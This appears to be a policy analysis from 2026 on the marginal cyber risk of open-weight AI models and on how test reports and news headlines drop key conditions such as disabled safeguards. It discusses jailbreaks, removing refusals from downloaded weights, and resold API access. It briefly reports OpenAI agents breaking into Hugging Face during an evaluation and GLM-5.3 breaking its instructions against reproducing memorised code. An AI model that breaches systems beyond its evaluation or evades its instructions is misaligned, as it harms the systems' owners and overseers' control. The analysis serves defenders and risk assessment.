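| 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

As long as the new model is better than the old one, publishing it adds 40 times as many successful attacks as hosting it. But hosting prevents 97.5 attacks in the first row and fewer than 10 in the fourth, because a host's safeguards can only withhold abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere.

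A release can also have low marginal risk even when attacks do a great deal of harm. In the last row, the developer could truthfully say that its release adds no risk, even though 100 attacks succeed that year.

Comparing success rates leaves out price. If a new model had the same 8% success rate as the existing one but cost much less to run, people might attempt 1,500 attacks instead of 1,000. That would add 40 successes, twice as many as publishing the more capable model would.

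### Where the argument comes from

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) credits an earlier policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, with urging people to consider the marginal risk of open models. The brief suggested comparing open models with closed models or older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) then turned the idea into a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*.

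Kapoor and colleagues objected that researchers often showed that an open model could help with something harmful without checking whether people could do it without the model. Under their method, an assessor first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. They applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They said the omissions left those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not make the studies wrong.

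They also applied the method to one cyber threat, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it. Closed models were not obviously safer, since a company hosting one would struggle to tell a criminal's search for flaws from a defender's.

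That finding dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Both assumptions look weaker now. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The low verdict may well have been right in 2024, but it is weak evidence about the risk from a model released in 2026.

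The added risk from an open release also depends on what it is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues allow an assessor to compare it with the situation today or with a hosted release of the same model. In the example, the open release adds 20 successes by the first comparison and 19.5 by the second. The gap would be much larger if the host's safeguards were weak, because the hosted release would already have given attackers much of the benefit.

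The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November 2026, reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. It also warns that a comparison made at release can't show how much harm will follow, partly because later fine-tuning can change the model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, AISI reported a gap of four to seven months between leading open and closed models, down from the six to ten months its internal tests had found for open models released between January and September 2025.

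AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years of security experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. For each open model, AISI then looked for closed models with similar scores and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, at all four difficulty levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

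The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the most capable closed models. DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind on long attacks, and the published range fits GLM-5.2 better.

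Measuring the gap in months leaves out that the open models were also much cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make more attempts with them.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the open models' best performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It cautioned that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

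Later results suggest that they can, at least in part. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in mid-July, finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. That was about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. But by then the best closed models finished it six or seven times out of ten, so the gap looks much shorter when measured by first success than by reliability. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Every publicly tested model scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has now solved some too. Irregular still found the best closed models clearly better at continuing a long operation after setbacks.

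GLM-5.3 is the best comparison with Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, and its weights came out four to five months after Anthropic announced that model. For other kinds of work, the gap may be close to zero. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* cites tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws.

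By 1 December OpenAI's closed Astra models had solved AISI's hardest range, a result the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). OpenAI released the first Astra model in September, so if open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI says it is uncertain whether the gap will change, so these dates are a rough guide for planning, not a forecast.

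### Time to prepare

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an attempt to use that time. Vetted defenders got Mythos Preview in April, which gave them a head start of more than four months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, attackers could also have tried it in April, although they would still have had to get past its safeguards.

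By autumn, software makers were fixing flaws very quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said large companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Installing so many fixes can also cause problems. American officials were investigating outages that appear to have come partly from widespread patching, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

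Preparation can make a later release less harmful while increasing its marginal risk. Suppose that, during months of delay, defenders fix most of the flaws the older open model can exploit, so that its success rate falls from 8% to 3%. The new model finds subtler flaws, so its rate falls only from 10% to 8%. Releasing the new model after the delay therefore leads to 80 successes per 1,000 attempts, instead of the 100 it would have led to before the patches. But the older model alone would now produce only 30, so the release adds 50 successes, compared with 20 before the patches. A developer that had calculated the marginal risk before the patches would have to recalculate it.

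Project Glasswing can help the makers of widely used software, but a head start does little for organisations that don't install updates or that leave passwords and old systems exposed.

### How OpenAI and Moonshot argued for release

OpenAI justified publishing gpt-oss-120b with an inability argument and with the argument that the model added little to the open models people already had. Wallace and colleagues say they relied on the second argument more than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little after publishing the weights.

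The evidence for the second argument was mostly about biology, where the researchers compared gpt-oss with three other open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For hacking, they compared it only with OpenAI's closed model o3. A result below o3 helps show that gpt-oss was not very capable, but it can't show how much gpt-oss added for an attacker who already had DeepSeek R1.

The comparison with o3 has some value as a measure of marginal risk. Because o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tests, anyone with an account could probably have got most of its help on similar tasks. But OpenAI could monitor that account and close it. The researchers also acknowledge that they judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and that other differences, such as how easily people can fine-tune or run a model, could matter.

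When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it compared the risk of releasing weights with what existing models could already do. It said it aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to the news story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It also argued that open models improve security by helping more organisations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

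If "frontier" includes closed models, as "absolute" suggests, Moonshot could keep to its principle and still give attackers much more than they had. Suppose the best closed model gives attackers a 10% success rate but its host blocks most misuse, and the best open model gives them 8%. An open model at 10% wouldn't extend the frontier, but it would add 20 successes per 1,000 attempts. By AISI's estimate, such a release could let attackers run a model this capable without a host four to seven months sooner.

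K3.1 Pro scores 81% on Moonshot's exploit test, up from 33% for Kimi K3, so an attacker who had been using K3 would gain a great deal from the new model even if hosted models were better still. The more useful comparison is with GLM-5.3, which CAISI had called the most cyber-capable open model in September. If K3.1 Pro is no better at hacking than GLM-5.3, its marginal risk may be low, and Moonshot would have a stronger argument than its comparison with frontier models.

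### Small steps and single decisions

Even a correct verdict of low marginal risk can mislead when many developers rely on the same argument. Suppose five open models appear over two years, and each raises attackers' success rate by two percentage points, so that the rate climbs from 0% to 10%. Over 1,000 attempts, each model adds only 20 successes, and each developer can say that its model is a small step beyond what attackers already have, but the five models together add 100 successes.

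Wallace and colleagues raise this danger themselves. They advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical levels without any single large jump. A fixed limit on capability would eventually stop the series. Developers could also report how much each release adds over both the latest open models and those available on one fixed date. The fifth model would then add 20 successes over the latest models and 100 over the fixed-date ones.

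The usual reply is that withholding one model changes little. Lawfare argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for many kinds of hacking and are improving fast. If a competitor will publish an equally good model in a few months, a developer that withholds its own loses users and protects the public only briefly.

That is partly right, but a short delay still has some value. If publishing a model adds 20 successful attacks a year and a competitor would release an equal one after six months, withholding it prevents about ten. The delay helps more if defenders use it well, and still more if the model is far ahead of other open models. The reply is therefore weakest for the leading developer and much stronger for a company whose model only matches existing ones.

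The reply can also be circular. Suppose existing models give attackers an 8% success rate, and two companies are each about to publish a model that gives 10%. Each reasons that the other will publish anyway, so its own release adds no risk. If both publish, there are 20 more successes in 1,000 attempts, which neither verdict includes. If both had held back, those successes would not have happened, at least until a third company published a similar model.

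Developers could escape this by agreeing on a limit, or a government could impose one. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws, according to the same news story about Moonshot. The proposal was still open for public comment. If rules like these covered open weights, a company that held back a model would have less reason to fear that a domestic rival would publish one instead.

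### What attackers are using

All these arguments assume that attackers use the models already available. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. On 5 December the FBI issued a notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describing campaigns since at least October against several kinds of critical infrastructure around the world. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that an executive order requires American agencies to call AI "super intelligence".

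Some attackers don't need the latest open models. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many groups use older ones, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. CyberScoop reported that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an AI agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

This is good evidence that an existing baseline is available to criminals in practice. It supports the verdict that a new open model about as capable as the old ones adds little risk, at least for simple attacks. None of the weaknesses in the NCSC's cases were new, and the agency said that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

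We can infer much less about harder attacks from the same evidence. Criminals who break in through old, unpatched flaws have not shown that they can build new exploits for a well-defended browser. A model that lets them do so could add a great deal of risk, even though their current models are good enough for easy targets. Anyone who concludes that attackers "already have this" should therefore specify the kind of attack.

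The NCSC also found that the automated tools let attackers work faster and more persistently at low cost, even though the individual techniques were familiar. An assessor who asked only whether attackers could do something new would have found little marginal risk and missed the rise in attacks. In the example, the number of attempts would rise above 1,000, but the success rate would not rise.

If criminals can buy resold access to a hosted model, the baseline should also include part of that model's ability, even though its weights are unpublished. How much to include depends on which safeguards still apply to the resold account. The baseline can also fall when a host finds and closes such accounts.

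Officials' accounts of the trend are hard to reconcile. On 3 November British officials still said that the wave of newly found flaws had not led to a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Reports may have arrived late, or attackers may have switched to AI faster than the total number of attacks grew. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but that doesn't mean GLM-5.3 caused it, particularly if many groups use older models.

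Such reports also don't show which models attackers prefer. Investigators can often recognise an attack tool, and the FBI's notice lists signs such as very rapid requests and file names containing "Artex", the name of one tool. But the same tool can run on different models, so these signs don't identify the model. AI-assisted attacks may also be easier to notice than others for now, because the tools create so much conspicuous activity on a network, though the NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier.

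Developers also report misuse of their own models. Wallace and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 and 2025 reports on malicious uses of its models as evidence that attackers use AI to write phishing messages or exploits. In such reports, a developer can identify the model with certainty and sometimes describe what the attacker asked for. But the reports cover only the misuse that the company caught on its own service.

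Counting these reports could therefore mislead readers about which models attackers use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 60 attacks with private copies of open models and 40 with hosted models. If hosts catch half of the attacks that use their services and nobody can identify the private copies, the published record will show 20 attacks with hosted models and none with open ones. A developer could cite that record as proof that open models add little risk, but the attacks with open models would be missing only because no host logged them.

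Attackers can also be interested in a model without using it successfully. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use it. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-made malware researchers had seen was not very good, and that attackers' skill had not caught up with their ambitions. If that was still true in the autumn, attackers' success rate with existing models may be well below what test scores suggest, and a new model that takes less skill to use would add more risk than a comparison of scores predicts.

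## How test reports and their readers lose the conditions

Testers usually write a long report on a model's cyber risk, their organisation publishes a summary, and journalists turn the summary into a headline. Each writer has to leave something out, and the test conditions are easy to drop because the verdict seems complete without them.

### What CAISI put in an appendix

In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI measured American models' hacking ability with system-level safeguards disabled but tested their safeguards on the public versions. CAISI explains this difference only in a chart caption and in an appendix, on page 19 of 21. It left the explanation out of the executive summary and the web page presenting the key findings, though it did include another condition on the web page, that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

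The missing explanation matters most for the comparison with stronger models. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 is the only one of the four that the public can use as CAISI tested it, so the scores are not a reliable ranking of how much each model helps an attacker.

CAISI's best-known finding is that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar cyber capabilities, but Opus 4.6 is not among the models listed in the appendix as having had their safeguards disabled for the capability tests.

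CAISI also used ExploitBench to measure both capability and safeguards. For capability, it counted the flags a model captured. For safeguards, it ran ten of the tasks on public versions of the models and counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or the host blocked it. "CAISI's ExploitBench result" could therefore mean either measurement unless the writer specifies which.

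GLM-5.2 never refused in those ten exploit-building tasks, which had no openly malicious framing. In another test, CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. "GLM-5.2 refuses malicious requests" and "GLM-5.2 helps build exploits" are both accurate, but a reader who sees only one will be misled. The exploit-building result is the better guide to risk, since few criminals would tell a model their intentions.

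CAISI warns that its safeguard results give only a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open model. Its testers used only prompts, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals. CAISI also ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so its results apply to a private copy of the model. Z.ai's hosted service may screen requests, so it might block more of them than CAISI's copy did.

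The safety nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. This is compatible with CAISI's results if SaferAI's tasks were more like requests to build an exploit than openly criminal requests.

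Claude's refusals prevented SaferAI from finishing one benchmark. That is good evidence about Claude's safeguards, but it leaves the capability comparison incomplete. Counting refused tasks as failures can make a strong model look weak, while switching the safeguards off, as CAISI did, produces a score for a version that ordinary users cannot get. Testers can defend either choice if they tell readers which one they made.

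### Kimi K3, "significantly below" the leaders

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the hosted model and four days before it was due to publish the weights. They concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the most capable recent models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
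| Attempts that finished The Last Ones | Not given | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

The American models ran with system-level safeguards disabled. K3 kept its own safeguards, but these did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI disclosed both facts on the same page as the results, so their readers were much more likely to notice the test conditions than readers of the GLM-5.2 report.

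The comparison shows which model has more skill, but a model's usefulness to an attacker also depends on how often it helps. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on networks like The Last Ones. K3 helps every time and completes about ten. With its safeguards off, a leading closed model would complete about 65, based on its six or seven completions out of ten. If the host's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the closed model would complete only six or seven, fewer than K3. The two models would be equally useful if the host let through about 15% of attempts.

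These rates are rough, since they come from only ten attempts per model in a network with no defenders. At K3's 10% success rate, an attacker who can retry without getting caught would have about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, roughly the same as in a single attempt with the best closed models.

For attacks on V8, however, even a closed model that helped only occasionally would be more useful than K3, at least until someone trained K3 further, because K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws. A "less capable" model can therefore be more useful for attacking a small, badly defended company even though it is less useful against a hardened browser.

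The same reasoning applies to defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because stronger American models had refused to help. WaterISAC (2026), which shares security information among water utilities, promoted a training session called "The Sandbox Let It Out. The Guardrails Locked Us Out" about the incident. The Israeli news site CTech observes that attackers can use open or modified models, while companies and professional security teams are more likely to rely on restricted ones.

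K3's average would have ranked second a few months earlier. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, the model finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. K3 averaged 17 and finished the range once.

UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. In July, AISI and CAISI reached nearly the same conclusion about K3. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, whereas Moonshot was about to let anyone download K3. Mythos Preview was still the more capable model, but the K3 finding was arguably more urgent for a small company with poor defences.

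Shen (2026) reported the scores accurately in the South China Morning Post, but the headline, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave a more reassuring impression. The opening sentence presented the study as a challenge to Washington's anxiety about the rapid rise of Chinese open-source AI. In the paragraphs that followed, Shen gave K3's ExploitBench results but did not mention that the American models' safeguards had been disabled or that K3's own had failed.

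K3's scores are reassuring for people in Washington who fear that China has overtaken the United States in offensive AI. But the one completed run is a reason for more concern among those who fear that criminals will soon have a free model that can attack a company without much help.

### Why two assessments of GLM-5.3 seem to disagree

In September 2026, CAISI and Anthropic each assessed GLM-5.3. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far but clearly weaker than the best American models, about four months behind them on a combined measure. Anthropic found that it built complete exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. People who read only the headlines could have formed opposite impressions. Axios had already described the model in August as "nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI", and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026)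 again emphasised how close it was.

The two findings differ partly because Anthropic and CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic chose Mythos Preview, which it had announced five months earlier, while CAISI used the best American scores available in September. A model four or five months behind the frontier should be close to the leader of five months ago and well behind the current one, so the two findings support each other more than they conflict.

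CAISI and Anthropic also scored the tests differently. Vonk explains that CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench was 61.1%, and Anthropic's was 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, or 12%.

If each attempt at each flaw had the same 12% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one complete exploit for about 32% of the flaws. The real figure is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster on the easier flaws. The remaining gap to 61.1% must come from partial credit and any other differences in how the two organisations ran the test.

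Anthropic's method fits an attacker who gets only one chance, such as one whose failure would alert the defenders. CAISI's method better fits an attacker who can practise in private. Neither figure is the share of real attacks that would succeed, although a reader could easily mistake 61.1% for that.

The best American score in CAISI's comparison was 100%, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also scored on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored only 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, so a perfect score doesn't show that the model can exploit every flaw. On the harder ExploitGym, CAISI's figures were 9.4% for GLM-5.3 and 44.4% for the best American model, a much wider gap in relative terms.

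Test results can also depend on whether a model has already seen the code. Irregular's researchers added flaws to open-source code, tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them, and reviewed some of the successful runs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the runs they reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot what someone has changed. It might do much worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen.

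Pogorelec's headline also omits a condition. Using memorised code broke no rules in the flaw-finding tests. GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in separate tests, where Irregular had told it not to output code from memory. Pogorelec explains this in the article, but someone who reads only the headline might conclude that the model cheated in all of Irregular's tests, including its attacks on simulated networks.

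Estimates of how many months open models are behind also depend on the measure. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, while Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index from the research group Epoch AI and put it six to seven months behind. AISI had estimated four to seven months for GLM-5.2. The Decoder's headline gave only the low end, "just four months ago", although the article gave the full range. Three months could make a considerable difference to a company planning when to finish a security upgrade.

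CAISI and Anthropic both measured the capabilities of American models with safeguards off, so their scores don't compare what a criminal could get from GLM-5.3 with what that criminal could get from the public version of an American model. Vonk concludes that comparing the scores mostly shows who has access to "the version without brakes". Fasano and colleagues tested safeguards separately, and their ways around GLM-5.3's refusals failed on safeguarded Claude models. But that test measured whether a model would comply, not how many exploits it could build.

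### Four misreadings

#### "Below the threshold" as "safe"

A developer sets a threshold to decide when it needs stronger protection, but a model can do harm without reaching it. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, the highest threshold. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI says Astra was not involved, so the break-in probably involved a model rated below Critical.

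The break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, so it is weak evidence about what ordinary users could do with the same model. But it does show that a model rated below Critical can cause real damage in some circumstances. xAI came close to this misreading in its system card for Grok 4.20, where it inferred that the model did not substantially increase cyber risk because its abilities did not exceed the current frontier.

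#### "The safeguards are sufficient" as "the model can't do it"

Axios didn't account for safeguards when it claimed that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the requests rerouted from Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 had built some exploits with its safeguards off. Readers could make the same mistake with Fable 5's score of zero, which reflects the classifiers and not the model's ability.

The June shutdown shows why it matters whether a model is incapable of cyberattacks or only blocked by safeguards. SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes Amazon's discovery as a way to bypass the safeguards that keep the models from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 had been incapable of that work, a bypass would not have helped attackers, and the government would have had little reason to act.

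#### A verdict on a hosted model as a verdict on open weights

Shen's article is another example. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights were due to be released, and the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run. Shen still used their result to address a concern about open-source AI.

For K3 as Moonshot first released it, this was not a serious mistake, because the hosted version's safeguards had not held the model back. But the tests could not cover what other people might do with the weights. By October, Moonshot had trained K3 further into K3.1 Pro, which was far better at building exploits. Moonshot had more resources than most attackers, but its result shows that K3's July scores were far below what further training could achieve.

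GLM-5.3 shows more clearly how quickly the conditions can change. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August with screening and monitoring for its own service. About two weeks later, anyone could download the weights and run them without either. A verdict that relied on those measures in mid-August would have been wrong about private copies by the end of the month, even if nobody had altered the model.

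#### An old verdict as a current one

CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model "when it was released", in June. By the time CAISI put its summary online on 17 July, Moonshot had released the hosted version of K3 and planned to publish the weights within ten days. Someone who shortened CAISI's sentence to "GLM-5.2 is the most capable open-weight model" would soon have been wrong.

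Findings about what open models cannot do also go out of date. In July, Irregular found that GLM-5.2 could not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, though it often got through the early stages (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). By the end of October, Irregular had found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none of the 13.

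A model's abilities can change while its name stays the same. A later build of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones twice as often as the build AISI tested in April. It was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Quoting the April result for "Mythos Preview" without a date would have understated the later build's abilities.

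### Zero Energy and the version nobody can buy

The opposite mistake is to read a safeguards-off score as a measure of public danger. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cyber range. The announcement is a good test of how readers handle such a score because AISI made the condition easy to find. AISI stated in the second paragraph that the models had run with their cyber safeguards disabled and that the results do not reflect public deployment. It repeated both points in the abstract of its accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

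The range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 attempts it completed, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

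AISI was especially struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating because the models, given only a broad goal, had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target.

Some news coverage preserved the main condition, that safeguards were off. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) put "with safeguards off" directly below the headline. But *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) left it out of both the headline and the short description that appears with a shared link.

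The Polish technology site Benchmark.pl went further with *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026), which means "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours. Experts spent months building it". ChatGPT is the product the public uses, but AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public. "British security" also sounds like a real system, although the network in the test belonged to an invented company.

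The five hours in all three headlines come from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reports, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The comparison with months of work by experts is also misleading, because it doesn't show how long human attackers would need. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it compares the time needed to build a test with the time needed to pass it.

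A headline has no room for the other ways Zero Energy differs from a real company. It has automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the results can't show whether the models would avoid detection. It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through. A set-up mistake by AISI also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. They still had no passwords, but they effectively started partway inside the network.

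The result still matters despite these limits. AISI calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", and believes the models can probably do more than the range required. The version it tested is also closer to real-world use than its pre-release status suggests. OpenAI gives a smaller group of approved security users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra and monitors how they use it. Anyone who took over an approved account might get much of the same help, and anyone who stole the weights could get all of it. If open models stay only months behind, attackers may eventually get similar abilities without stealing an account or weights.

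How to read a score therefore depends on the decision it informs. A company deciding how soon to strengthen its network can use the safeguards-off score as a warning of the capabilities attackers may have before the work is finished, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was reasonable to tell organisations to act now. The safeguards matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what an ordinary ChatGPT subscriber can do today. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused most requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, and it told The Guardian that it had tightened the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before launch.

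### How common the errors are

No study appears to have measured how often readers make any of these mistakes. The headlines about Kimi K3 and Zero Energy show that journalists sometimes leave out conditions, but a few headlines from one year can't show whether this is usual. They also can't show what readers believed, since many may have gone on to read the article. The evidence is weaker still for thresholds and old verdicts, because the Hugging Face break-in and Irregular's two results show that the misreading would have been wrong but don't show that many people made it.

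Researchers could fairly easily check whether a verdict's conditions reach readers. They could collect the coverage of ten well-documented verdicts and record whether each condition appears in the headline, in the first few paragraphs or anywhere at all. They could then show the articles to readers and ask what a member of the public could do with the model. If most readers still answered wrongly when the condition was in the second paragraph, testers would have a strong reason to state it in the verdict itself, for example by writing "with safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra solved our hardest range".

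### Six questions to ask

A reader can catch most of these errors by asking six questions about a verdict. The table applies them to CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind the best American models.

| Question | Answer for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| Which version did the testers use, and with which safeguards? | The American models had their safeguards off, according to Vonk. |
| What counted as success, and over how many attempts? | On ExploitBench, the best of three attempts at each task, with credit for partial progress. |
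| What did the testers compare the model with? | The best American scores, not what criminals could already use. |
| Who can use the model, and what could stop them? | Anyone can download it, and no host can monitor or withdraw a private copy. |
| Would the verdict survive a jailbreak, fine-tuning or a new form of release? | The weights are already public. More training could close some of the gap, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. |
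| When did the testers publish, and what has changed since? | 17 September 2026. Moonshot has since published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. |

GLM-5.3 is four months behind models that most criminals cannot use without safeguards, but it has been available to all criminals since August. This suggests that a hospital should not delay replacing its old systems, but a security team that had read only "four months behind" might decide to wait for the next budget.
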